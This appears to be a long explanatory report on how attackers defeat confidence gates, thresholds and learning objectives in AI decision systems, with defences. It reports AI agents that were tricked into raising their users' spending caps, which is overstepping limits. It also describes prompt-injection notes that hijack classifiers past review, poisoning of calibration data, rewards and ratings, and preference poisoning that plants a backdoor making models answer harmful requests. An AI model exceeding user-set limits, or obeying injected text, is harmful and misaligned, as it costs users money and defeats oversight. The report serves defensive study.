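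### How many wrong answers get past the gate

Many of these wrong answers would have gone to a reviewer, because the model gave them with low confidence. Birur and colleagues therefore took the decisions each model had made correctly with at least 0.85 confidence, and counted how often an attack changed them to wrong answers that also had at least 0.85 confidence.

| Models | Confident decisions steered past review |
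|---|---|
| Jev 1.13, Jev 1.14, strands-2B and clef | 0.3% to 4.9% |
| decider-4b and gpt-6-luna | About one in five |
| GLiNER2.5 | Nearly nine in ten |

On the first four models, the typical successful attack gave the wrong answer a confidence between 0.61 and 0.75, so the gate caught most of these attacks. GLiNER2.5 typically gave the attacker's answer with a confidence of 0.99, so almost no usable cut-off would have helped.

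High confidence before the attack protected some models but not others. The attack succeeded on 21% of targets where Jev's confidence was highest, compared with 62% where it was lowest. For gpt-6-luna, the rates were 84% and 89%.

The low rates for the first four models may understate the risk, because the search stopped as soon as the model chose the wrong answer and didn't try to raise the model's confidence in it. Results from other tests of Jev are mixed. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, found that Jev had low confidence on all of the few harmful requests that their strongest attack got past it, so a gate would have caught them. Hu and colleagues, who allowed a wider range of edits, found that 13.8% of attacked requests ended in a wrong automatic action at a cut-off of 0.8. *One Word Opens the Gate* (2026) finds that other decision models appear as confident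 in their reversed decisions as they were in the original ones.

An attacker who knows about the gate can do much better with very little effort. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, asked five models to sort news articles into four topics. They set each gate to send about 5% of untouched articles to a reviewer. Then they added a note to each article presenting a false topic as verified.

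On the three general language models, the gate that sends uncertain cases to a reviewer missed between 36% and 73% of the wrong answers that the plain note caused. Confidence had looked like a good warning sign in a test with fifteen kinds of added text, where a wrong answer caused by an attack had lower confidence than a normal answer 92% to 93% of the time.

Both results can be true because nearly all normal answers have high confidence scores. If 95% of them score above 0.70, a firm that can review only 5% has to set its cut-off at about 0.70. A wrong answer at 0.73 still passes, even though it scores lower than almost every normal answer. To catch it, the firm would have to raise the cut-off and review more of its honest customers' cases.

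Yao and colleagues then added one sentence claiming that the false topic was certain. The attacker needed no test queries and didn't have to know the cut-off. The table shows how often each attack both changed the topic and avoided review in the larger of their two tests on news.

| Model | False topic stated | False topic stated as certain |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 23% | 95% |
| Kimi-K3 | 17% | 100% |
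| Qwen3.8-Flash | 16% | 99% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 1% | 58% |
| Jev 1.14 | 7% | 10% |

Letting the gate send 10% of untouched articles to review instead of 5% barely helped, as it still missed at least 86% of the wrong answers on the three general models. Jev did far better than the others in the table, but a more determined attacker, who could query Jev and combine prepared pieces of text, changed its answer on 78% of articles.

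Separating the article from the instructions worked better than checking the model's confidence afterwards. The researchers put markers around each article and told the model to treat everything inside them as data. When these rules were in the developer's standing instructions, the claim of certainty changed only 1% to 3% of answers on the three general models. Placement mattered a lot for gpt-6-luna, which still gave the wrong topic for 33% of articles when the rules came after the question. The test covered only news articles and a few attacks written to get around the rules, so an insurer would have to repeat it on its own claims.

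Moving the cut-off can't fix a gate when an attacker has reversed the order of the confidence scores. Khanmohammadi and colleagues altered images without changing a vision-language model's answers. The area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, rose from 0.30 to 0.80.

With half of the answers wrong, a gate that accepted answers at random would have an area under the risk-coverage curve of about 0.50. If every wrong answer ranked below every right one, risk would be zero up to a coverage of one half and 1 − 0.5/c at any higher coverage c, giving an area of about 0.15. The reverse order would give about 0.85. The attack therefore took the gate from fairly useful to nearly as bad as possible, although few claimants could carry it out.

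### Filling the reviewers' queue

An attack that fails to change a model's answer can still cause harm by lowering the model's confidence. Birur and colleagues' failed attacks still lowered confidence below 0.85 for between 66% and 91% of previously confident decisions, depending on the model. Each of those decisions would have gone to a reviewer unnecessarily.

Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims a day. Its software normally settles 90% of them and sends the other 1,000 to ten reviewers. Each reviewer works 480 minutes a day and spends 4 minutes on a claim, so together they can handle 1,200. A saboteur submits 500 of the day's 10,000 claims, adding text to claims that the software would otherwise have settled confidently. The added text changes none of the software's answers, but it pushes 66% to 91% of the 500 below the confidence cut-off.

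| | Lower rate (66%) | Higher rate (91%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the other 9,500 claims | 950 | 950 |
| Reviews of the saboteur's claims | 330 | 455 |
| Total reviews per day | 1,280 | 1,405 |
| Growth of the backlog per day | 80 | 205 |
| Backlog after 20 working days | 1,600 | 4,100 |

At the higher rate, the wait for a new claim to be reviewed would exceed three days by the end of the month. The saboteur could overload the reviewers with as few as 250 to 360 claims a day, or about 3% of the total.

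The insurer can't fix this by working through the backlog later. *Queue & AI* (2026) explains that a queue settles down only if the incoming work takes less time than the staff have. In this example, 1,405 claims at 4 minutes each need 5,620 minutes a day, and the reviewers have 4,800. The reviewers could keep up by spending 3.4 minutes on each claim, but they would probably miss more. The insurer could also lower the cut-off to reduce the number of reviews, but more of a fraudster's wrong answers would then pass automatically.

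How easily a saboteur can send harmless cases to review depends on the model and the effort involved. Li, Huang and colleagues added a single reassuring sentence to harmless requests, which sent noticeably more of them to review on some models but had no clear effect on Jev. Birur and colleagues searched for text to suit each record, and even their failed attacks lowered Jev's confidence. An insurer using Jev may therefore be safe from a saboteur who makes little effort but not from one willing to make a few dozen queries per claim.

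An attacker may also want to choose who reviews a case. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) studies systems that send each case to whichever person or model should handle it best. Small changes to the input can send a case to a less suitable reviewer, or send extra cases to a particular one. If the insurer paid outside assessors for each claim, a dishonest assessor could profit by drawing extra claims to themselves, even if every claim were true.

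### What reviewers catch

A reviewer who reads the whole claim has a good chance of noticing the attacks in JevBreak. The added text openly names the answer the attacker wants, and the original evidence is still there. Birur and colleagues did not try to hide the text from people, because they were studying decisions that nobody reads. But a reviewer who is short of time, or who sees the software's answer first, may not read the whole claim carefully.

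Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

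The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took more work. An insurer could be encouraging the same mistake if its form lets a reviewer approve a claim with one click but requires a written explanation to refuse it.

Other studies find much weaker effects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Most of the nine used people with no stake in the task, such as paid online workers judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the rate of automation bias was 3.9% among cadets at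 the US Military Academy and 9.0% among the general public.

An insurer's claims staff are doing their usual work, so they may resemble the experts in the more encouraging studies. But the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, and they did badly. The insurer could test its staff by planting known false claims in the queue and counting how many they catch with and without seeing the software's answer.

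There is less direct evidence about overload. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and that a firm may not notice until something goes wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality once the number of cases stays above what reviewers can handle and outsiders can easily add more. Both papers make arguments about how organisations work, and neither measures reviewers during an attack. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the experimental evidence on time pressure is mixed, and the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

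Unreliable reviewers also change which claims are worth sending to them. With reviewers who were always right, a review that cost 5 was worthwhile for any claim with a fraud probability p between 0.056 and 0.5. Suppose instead that reviewers pay one false claim in five by mistake, at a cost of 90 each, but never refuse an honest one. A review then has an expected cost of:

5 + 0.2 × p × 90 = 5 + 18p.

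Paying a claim automatically costs 90p, which is less than the cost of review when p is below about 0.07. Blocking it automatically costs 10 × (1 − p), which is less than the cost of review when p is above about 0.18. Review is therefore worthwhile only between 0.07 and 0.18. At a fraud probability of 0.2, the insurer's cheapest policy would be to block the claim without anyone reading it, even though four in five such claims are honest.

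## Can an attacker move the threshold itself?

An attacker can move a threshold by corrupting the data a firm uses to calculate it, or by changing the stored value directly. The system then judges every later case against the new threshold, so one successful attack can help many fraudsters without any of them changing their claims.

### Thresholds that come from data

Anyone who supplies some of the past cases used to calculate a threshold can shift it. The insurer based its threshold of 0.10 on the costs of its two kinds of error. Many firms can't estimate what their errors cost, or their scores aren't probabilities, so they calculate the threshold from past cases instead. They choose an alarm rate, such as 5%, and set the threshold at the score that 5% of normal cases exceed.

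Suppose the insurer collects the fraud scores of 1,000 claims that its investigators have cleared, and sets the threshold to flag the top 5%. The threshold is the 950th lowest score, and 50 honest claims lie above it. A fraud ring gets 30 more claims into the collection, all with extremely high scores. These might be genuine claims that look odd, so the investigators clear them too. The insurer now has 1,030 scores and puts the threshold at the 979th lowest. Of the 51 scores above it, 30 are planted and 21 are original. The threshold has moved from the 95th to about the 98th percentile of the original scores, and the software will pay any false claim that scores between the old threshold and the new one.

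| Planted extreme scores | Position of the threshold among clean scores | Clean claims above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95th percentile | 50 |
| 10 | 96th percentile | 40 |
| 30 | 98th percentile | 21 |
| 50 | 99.8th percentile | 2 |
| 53 | Above all of them | 0 |

With n clean scores, m planted ones and an alarm rate of α, about α × (n + m) scores lie above the threshold. The planted scores fill all of that space when

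m > α × (n + m), which is the same as m / (n + m) > α.

The threshold fails once the planted share of the data exceeds the alarm rate. Here, the ring planted 53 of the 1,053 scores, or 5.03%, just above the 5% alarm rate. A firm that lowers its alarm rate to reduce false alarms is easier to attack, because at 1% the ring would need to plant only 11 scores.

Lowering the threshold is much harder. If a saboteur plants 30 very low scores, the number of honest claims above the threshold rises only from 50 to 51. Raising that number to 100 would take 1,000 planted scores.

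The best protection is a calibration set that outsiders can't add to. The insurer could choose claims at random, have investigators check them thoroughly, and keep their scores separate from those of incoming claims. Random choice matters because the attacker's influence depends on its share of the calibration set. A ring that files 53 of the insurer's 10,000 daily claims has about 0.5% of the total, but could have 5% of a set made up only of claims that investigators cleared. The set goes out of date as repair prices and customers change, so the insurer has to replace it from time to time and check the new claims just as carefully.

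If the insurer has to use data that outsiders can influence, it can set the threshold with a robust estimate, which is one that a few bad values can't move far. For example, an insurer that expects at most 30 planted scores could discard the 30 highest before taking the 95th percentile. If the ring planted 30, the threshold would return to its original place. If nobody planted any, the insurer would flag 80 of 1,030 honest claims, or 7.8% instead of 5%. If the ring planted 60, 30 would remain and the threshold would again be near the 98th percentile.

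The insurer can also monitor how often the gate flags claims. After the ring stops sending odd claims, a threshold at the 98th percentile flags about 2% of honest claims instead of 5%. Such a drop could have an innocent cause, but it is a good reason to recheck the calibration set.

### Slow poisoning of detectors that retrain

Many detectors retrain on recent data to keep up with changes in normal behaviour. A firm might try to keep attacks out by retraining only on cases that raised no alarm. This prevents sudden jumps, but an attacker can still move the detector in small steps.

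Suppose the insurer flags any repair invoice that is more than 100 above the average of last month's accepted invoices. Honest invoices average 500 and always pass, so the limit starts at 600. A group of dishonest garages then supplies 10% of accepted invoices, each exactly at the limit. The new average is 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 600 = 510, so the limit rises to 610. The next month it rises to 611, and there it almost stops, because the honest invoices pull the average back. If the garages supply a share s of the invoices, the total rise approaches

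100 × s / (1 − s).

That is about 11 for a share of 10%, 100 for a share of 50%, and 900 for a share of 90%. An attacker with a small share of the data can't move this limit far, no matter how long they try.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), an early study of computer networks, examined a detector that keeps a central point representing normal traffic and flags anything more than a set distance away. An attacker can drag the centre towards a planned attack by sending traffic that the detector still accepts. The study proved a limit on how far the attacker can drag it. This limit depends on the mix of hostile and legitimate traffic and on how many false alarms the operator tolerates.

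The accepted region keeps its size as it moves, so if the attacker drags it one way, honest traffic on the other side falls outside and sets off false alarms. The study therefore recommends monitoring the false-alarm rate and switching off retraining when it passes a limit. In simulated attacks of 10,000 steps, a limit of 0.5% was high enough that small disturbances wouldn't switch retraining off. False alarms would give no such warning for the insurer's invoice rule, since raising the invoice limit lets more honest invoices pass as well as more dishonest ones. A saboteur might also trigger the safeguard deliberately, which would stop the detector from adapting.

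Later work applied the same idea to neural networks. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) examines sensor alarms in an industrial plant. The plant retrains the detector only on readings that caused no alarm, so the attacker has to make gradual, undetected changes to get the detector to accept a false water level it would originally have flagged. An attacker who doesn't know when the plant retrains has to submit poisoned readings repeatedly, which gives the operator more chances to notice.

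A firm can limit how fast a threshold may move. If the insurer allowed its invoice limit to rise by at most 1% a month, even garages that supplied nearly all the invoices could raise it only from 600 to about 676 in a year. But this only delays an attacker, and 1% a month may be too slow when repair prices really are rising. The insurer would also need to compare the current threshold with one calculated from a fixed, checked set of old invoices, and have someone explain any large difference.

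### Missed frauds in a bank's training data

The legitimate invoices protected the insurer because they far outnumbered the planted ones. A bank that compares each transfer with the same customer's past transfers is less protected, because a fraudster who controls an account can make a large share of its recent transfers.

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) simulated this attack over two months in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*. The fraudster submits transfers that resemble the customer's usual behaviour. If the bank's detector misses one, the bank records it as legitimate and adds it to the customer's history. At the next retraining, the model learns from it that such transfers are normal. The fraudster then steals larger amounts. The fraudster never tampers with the bank's database or its labels, because the bank adds the wrong labels itself.

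The researchers used real transfers from an Italian bank, with names and account details disguised. The data for the bank's detectors covered 475,767 transfers by 58,508 customers between October 2014 and February 2015. About 1% were frauds, most of them synthetic and created with a procedure that banking experts had checked. The researchers attacked six common types of detector, which retrained every one or two weeks. Before the attack, each detector caught more than 90% of frauds and wrongly flagged 4.4% to 9.4% of legitimate transfers.

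In the study, the fraudster had one of three levels of knowledge. With full knowledge, the fraudster could copy the detector exactly. With partial knowledge, the fraudster knew which features the detector used, how often it retrained, and some of the victims' past transfers. With no knowledge of the detector, the fraudster had only some of those past transfers. In the last two cases, the fraudster had to build a substitute detector from other banking data.

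| Fraudster's knowledge | How often the bank detected the attack | Amount stolen | Reduction in theft from the researchers' defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Never | Up to €1 million from 30 victims | 18% to 84% |
| Partial or none | 55% to 91% of the time | €41,995 to €388,342 on average | 32% to 96%, and sometimes 100% |

Even when the bank noticed, it was often too late, since attacks could last up to a couple of months. Flagging one fraudulent transfer protected only that customer, while the fraudster continued with the others.

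Some of these transfers would have fooled the detector without any retraining, so the total losses don't show how much poisoning added. The fraudster with no knowledge of the detector also had an unusual advantage, because the substitute learned from 588,211 older transfers at the same bank. The researchers acknowledge that banks don't publish such data. They also assumed that the bank learns of a fraud only when its detector flags it. Many real customers would notice the missing money and complain, and the bank could then correct the label.

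Discarding extreme values, which helped with the 30 planted scores, does little here because the fraudster deliberately makes ordinary transfers. A defence that looked for outliers in the training data brought no significant improvement. Paladini and colleagues instead created artificial frauds from the bank's legitimate transfers, keeping the amount and time but changing details that a fraudster would find hard to imitate, such as the recipient and the connection. They added the artificial frauds that the detector missed to its training data, correctly labelled as fraud.

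This defence produced the reductions in the table for five of the six detectors. The sixth, which combined two models, improved less and sometimes got worse. False alarms also rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. A bank that wrongly flagged 500 of every 10,000 honest transfers before the defence would wrongly flag about 567 to 914 with it.

Waiting before retraining would probably help too. If the bank waited to label a transfer legitimate until the customer had time to read a statement, customers would report many frauds before they entered the training data as legitimate. The bank could still add confirmed frauds immediately. However, its data on customers' normal spending would be several weeks old, which might cause more false alarms around holidays. Poisoned feedback can do further harm if the bank also uses it to estimate the cost of each kind of error.

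### How conformal prediction sets its threshold

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with at least a chosen probability. A firm can use it as a gate by acting automatically when the set holds one answer and calling a reviewer when it holds several.

Suppose the insurer wants to send each claim to one of four departments, and wants the set to contain the right one at least 90% of the time. It takes 99 old claims whose right department it knows. For each, it calculates a strangeness score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right department. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) gives the general rule for the threshold. With n old cases and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold is the score in position

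(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up,

counting from the lowest. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the insurer uses the 90th lowest score.

If the 90th lowest score is 0.70, the set for a new claim includes every department with a strangeness score of 0.70 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.30. For a claim whose four departments have probabilities of 0.55, 0.35, 0.07 and 0.03, the set contains the first two, and a person chooses between them.

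If the new claim is the same kind of case as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee holds even if the model is uncalibrated or poor, though a poor model will produce large sets. Choosing a threshold by trial and error on old data gives no comparable guarantee about the next case.

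The argument requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order (*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, 2024). Planted calibration cases and altered new cases both violate this condition. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) shows that altered new cases can push the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer towards zero. Other conformal methods address this problem.

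### Poisoning the calibration scores

A saboteur can break the insurer's conformal gate by adding 11 claims to the calibration set, each with a strangeness score of 1. The threshold is then the 100th-lowest score (111 × 0.9 = 99.9, rounded up). Only 99 scores are clean, so the threshold becomes 1. Every prediction set then contains all four departments, and every claim goes to a reviewer.

A fraudster who wants more wrong automatic actions has to lower the threshold so that more sets leave out the right department. Adding 11 scores of zero barely helps, because the threshold only moves from the 90th clean score to the 89th. Reducing the guarantee from 90% to 80% would take 100 such scores. Planting a few extreme scores, which helped the fraudster with the fraud alarm, helps the saboteur with this gate.

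Changing existing calibration cases is more effective than adding new ones. If the fraudster can reduce five of the highest strangeness scores to zero, the threshold falls to the 85th clean score. The fraudster would have to add 50 scores to get the same result. The insurer should protect its old records from editing as well as control what enters the set.

*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) considers an attacker who can alter up to k calibration cases, each by a limited amount. It proposes conservative sets that allow for the worst such attack. In the insurer's case, a simple version for k = 5 would use the 95th lowest score instead of the 90th. If someone had reduced five high scores to zero, this would restore the original threshold. If nobody had, the sets would contain the right department 95% of the time, but more of them would hold several departments and need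 a reviewer. Because the paper limits how far each case can change, its threshold can be less cautious than this.

The risk is greater when several organisations calculate a shared threshold. Small insurers might do this because none has enough claims of its own. Each sends its scores to a central server but keeps its customers' records private, so the server can't check the scores against the claims. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) describes three ways a dishonest member could exploit this. Reporting scores near zero lowers the threshold, so the results leave out the truth too often. Reporting the highest possible scores raises the threshold until the results are too broad to be useful. Adding random noise to the scores makes the threshold unreliable. *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal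 Prediction* (2026) considers the same three attacks, except that in the third, the member sends random scores instead of adding noise to real ones.

The server could compare each member's scores with those of the others, which would easily expose a member that reported only zeros. It could also collect a threshold from each member and use the median. With 11 members, one dishonest member could move the median no further than the next honest member's value, and controlling it would take six. But an insurer with unusual customers could look dishonest in the comparison, and using the median gives up the exact guarantee that made conformal prediction attractive.

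### The threshold as a stored setting

However a firm calculates its threshold, it stores the result as a number in a file or database. Changing that number requires no knowledge of the model and leaves the model's scores unchanged, so tests of those scores would not detect it. If someone at the insurer raised the threshold from 0.10 to 0.30, the software would start paying claims with fraud probabilities between those values. At a fraud probability of 0.20, paying has an expected cost of 18 and blocking 8, so each such claim would cost the insurer an extra 10 on average.

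Firms can leave settings like this open without realising it. ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company's entire Cursor budget in one sitting* reports that the security company OX Security found such a setting in Cursor, an AI coding tool. By default, non-administrators could raise a team's spending limit above $1,000,000 or remove it. OX Security thought most teams would assume that only administrators could do this, partly because Cursor's documentation mentioned only them. Bills arrived hours or days later, so a team could easily miss the overspending at first.

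The insurer should start by listing who can change the threshold, including people who can edit the database directly and software that updates it automatically. A change log should then record the old value, the new value, the time and the person responsible. The log has to be stored where those people can't edit it. Otherwise, an insider could change the threshold in the morning, restore it in the evening and delete both entries.

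A digital signature can stop the gate from using an unauthorised value. The person who approves the threshold signs the settings file with a secret key, and the gate checks the signature whenever it loads the file. If someone changes 0.10 to 0.30 without the key, the check fails and the gate keeps the last approved settings. The file also needs a version number, because an attacker could otherwise restore an old file with a valid signature and a looser threshold. A signature can't help if the attacker has the key or persuades its holder to sign.

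Limits on AI agents raise the same problem, because an agent may be able to change the setting that is supposed to restrain it. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports a test by Cornell Tech and Yale in which most of ten leading models, working as agents, raised spending caps that their users had set. The caps failed because the agents could get the authority to change them.

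Circle, which provides wallets for AI agents, warns users never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email account. Anyone who can read the account could log in to the wallet and change its spending policies, so Circle tells users to enter the login code themselves. This is sensible advice, but it relies on every user following it, and many people want an agent because it can handle their email.

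A firm can rely less on the agent's behaviour by enforcing limits outside the agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends keeping hard limits, such as spending caps and lists of approved recipients, as close to the wallet as possible. The wallet then rejects any payment above the cap, whatever the agent requests. For decisions that need judgement, the paper suggests signed logs, human review and policy hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Even a small edit to the file almost always changes the hash, so an auditor can use it to check which rules were in force.

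Records help more with disputes than with prevention. Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates records of what each party to a purchase saw, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that these records don't help when an agent buys something its user didn't approve.

Any change to a limit should require approval from someone the limit doesn't bind. For a spending cap, that means a person using a login the agent can't access. For the insurer's threshold, it means someone other than the claims manager whose bonus depends on fast payments. The approver should see how many of last month's claims the change would have affected and how much the threshold has changed in total since the last full review. Otherwise, an insider could raise it from 0.10 to 0.30 in twenty routine-looking steps of 0.01.

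## Can an attacker change what the system is trying to achieve?

An attacker can change a system's objective by corrupting the outcomes it learns from or the human preferences that shape its training, or by getting it to follow new instructions while it runs. The system may then pursue the wrong goal competently, with accurate scores and the best threshold for the costs in its settings.

### False complaints and the cost of an error

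The insurer's threshold of 0.10 came from two costs: 10 for blocking an honest claim and 90 for paying a false one. If false complaints raise the insurer's estimate of the first cost to 60, the same formula gives a threshold of

60 / (60 + 90) = 0.40.

The software now pays every false claim that scores between 0.10 and 0.40. Suppose 100 claims a day fall in that range, with an average fraud probability of 0.25. Blocking them all would turn away 75 honest customers, at a true cost of 750. Paying them all lets 25 false claims through, at a cost of 2,250, so the insurer loses an extra 1,500 a day.

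Suppose the insurer uses lost customers to estimate the cost of wrongly blocking a claim. Last month it blocked 100 honest claims, and 5 of those customers cancelled policies worth 200 each, an average loss of 10 per blocked claim. This month it blocks another 100 honest claims and 5 customers cancel again, but 36 fraudsters whose claims it blocked also insist that they were honest and cancel. The insurer now counts 41 cancellations among 136 wrongly blocked customers, so its estimate rises to about 60 (41 × 200 / 136). The fraudsters lose almost nothing, because they took out the policies only to make false claims.

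Testing the model wouldn't reveal this problem. About a quarter of the claims in the range are false, as the model predicted, so it looks well calibrated. Complaints may even fall, because the software is blocking fewer people.

The damage is different if the insurer also uses reviewers. If each review costs 5, the software still pays automatically only when p is below 0.056, because that limit doesn't depend on the cost of blocking an honest claim. But it now blocks automatically only when 60 × (1 − p) is below 5, which means p must be above about 0.92 instead of 0.5. Claims between the two limits go to a reviewer. The false complaints cause no extra automatic payments, but they could easily overload the reviewers.

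### Poisoned rewards

Some systems learn by trial and error which action earns the highest reward. The simplest are bandit algorithms, named after "one-armed bandit" slot machines, which choose repeatedly among a few options and receive a reward only for the option they chose. Websites use them to select news articles and adverts. An insurer might use one to choose between two repair chains, with the customer's rating as the reward.

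A common version, called ε-greedy, usually picks the option with the best average so far but occasionally picks at random, in case another option is better than it looks. The chance of a random pick shrinks over time, for example to 1/t at decision t.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees each choice and can change its reward before the algorithm records it. The attacker wants the algorithm to keep choosing an inferior target option, and leaves that option's rewards alone. Whenever the algorithm tries a better option, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that option's average below the target's.

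The attack gets cheaper as it succeeds. Once the better option looks worse, the algorithm tries it only during random picks. With a chance of 1/t at each decision, the expected number of random picks in 10,000 decisions is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000 ≈ 9.8.

With two options, about half of these picks fall on the better one. Over a million decisions, the sum is only 14.4. It grows with the logarithm of the number of decisions, and so does the total change the attacker has to make to the rewards. Raising the inferior option's rewards instead would require a far larger total change, because the attacker would have to do it for almost every decision.

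In a simulation with two options, the algorithm chose the worse one 9,994 times in 10,000 under attack and 6 times without the attack. Jun and colleagues also attacked UCB, an algorithm that gives a larger bonus to options it has tried less often. Over 10 million decisions, it chose the worse option all but twice under attack, compared with 156 times without the attack.

These attackers could change a reward by any amount, but a customer rating has a minimum. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* that logarithmic effort is still enough when rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The attacker can report zero for every option except the one it wants chosen. They also proved that an attack on UCB needs at least roughly this much effort, because UCB never entirely stops trying any option.

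The harder part for a real attacker is getting access. A dishonest repair chain would have to break into the insurer's systems to change the ratings of a rival's real customers. It could achieve a similar effect by posting fake ratings of the rival, if the insurer didn't check that each rating came from a real repair.

### What it costs to learn safely

Researchers have built bandit algorithms that tolerate some corruption. The guarantees in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) weaken gradually as the total corruption grows. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improves on this with an algorithm that doesn't need the amount of corruption specified in advance.

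A firm could also use an algorithm designed to treat any reward as potentially hostile. The 2019 paper notes that such algorithms often have much weaker guarantees, a drawback that remains even when nobody attacks. They can also fail to protect the firm. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can steer nearly all of these algorithms' choices, with a total effort that shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the number of decisions. The algorithms guarantee good results only as measured by the rewards they receive, which is little help if the attacker has falsified those rewards.

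Rangi and colleagues let the algorithm check some rewards against the truth. They prove that this restores normal performance however much the attacker alters the rewards, and that the average number of checks needed grows only logarithmically with the number of decisions. But this works only if the algorithm can make extra checks when it needs them. If a firm caps the checks at a share of its decisions that shrinks toward zero, the algorithm cannot fully recover from an attacker who can alter rewards without limit.

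With at most B checks over T decisions, an algorithm can still limit the loss against a weaker attacker, who must commit to each change before seeing the algorithm's choice. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss is at most the smaller of the total corruption and T / √B. For a million decisions and 10,000 checks, T / √B is 10,000. Halving it would take 40,000 checks.

The insurer could start by phoning customers of whichever repair chain its software has almost stopped using, since their few ratings are the ones this attacker has to change. It could also look for unusual patterns. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduces a test that easily detects the earlier attacks on both algorithms, but also studies attacks that are harder to detect.

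### Poisoned preferences

Language models get part of their objective from people who compare two answers and choose the better one. Some developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer, and then train the language model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. With either method, an attacker who swaps the preferred and rejected answers can teach the model to prefer the wrong ones.

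Random label swaps do much damage only when they are common. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), the average gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected answers halved when 16.3% of labels were randomly swapped for a small reward model, and 32.6% for a larger one.

An attacker who chooses which labels to swap needs to swap far fewer. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular phrase appears in its input. Here, the phrase made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They poisoned either the comparisons or an earlier set of 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse, or both.

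| Refusal examples poisoned | Comparisons poisoned | Later training method | Result when the phrase appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | DPO | Almost no harmful answers |
| None | 2% | DPO | Harmful answers every time |
| 0.5% | Up to 1% | DPO | Harmful answers nearly every time |
| 2% | None | Reward model | Almost no harmful answers |
| None | 5% | Reward model | Few harmful answers |
| 2% | 5% | Reward model | The backdoor works |

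Some of these results come only from the smallest of the four models tested (1.7 billion parameters), but they still show why testing each dataset separately can mislead a developer. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples (90 of them) gave the backdoor a success rate above 90% before the later training. Later training on clean comparisons seemed to remove the backdoor, but training on poisoned ones brought it out again. A firm that bought the two datasets from different suppliers could test each on its own and find both nearly harmless.

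How many labels an attacker must swap depends on how far they want to move the model. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved this for DPO with a simplified type of model. During training, each comparison pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and swapping its label changes that push by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. An attacker can therefore calculate in advance which swaps add up to the change they want.

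In this proof, one swap can change the push by at most 2β, where β is a training setting. If the attacker's goal requires a total change of G, the attacker needs at least G / (2β) swaps. For example, if β is 1 and G is 200, the attacker needs at least 100 swaps. The real number may be much higher, because the available comparisons may not push in useful directions.

### Ratings from ordinary users

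Swapping labels requires access to the training data, but many services also train on ratings from their users. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user who can only write prompts and rate the answers. The user's prompts sometimes get the model to produce a false statement, and the user rates those answers positively. The developer later trains on these ratings along with everyone else's.

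When 200 of 2,000 ratings came from the attacker, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. The attack also worked with false financial news and insecure code. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who relied on that test wouldn't have noticed the attack.

Ordinary ratings did little to weaken the attack. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, or about 1%, the model chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no poisoning. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, and the ordinary ratings, which concern other subjects, don't counteract them.

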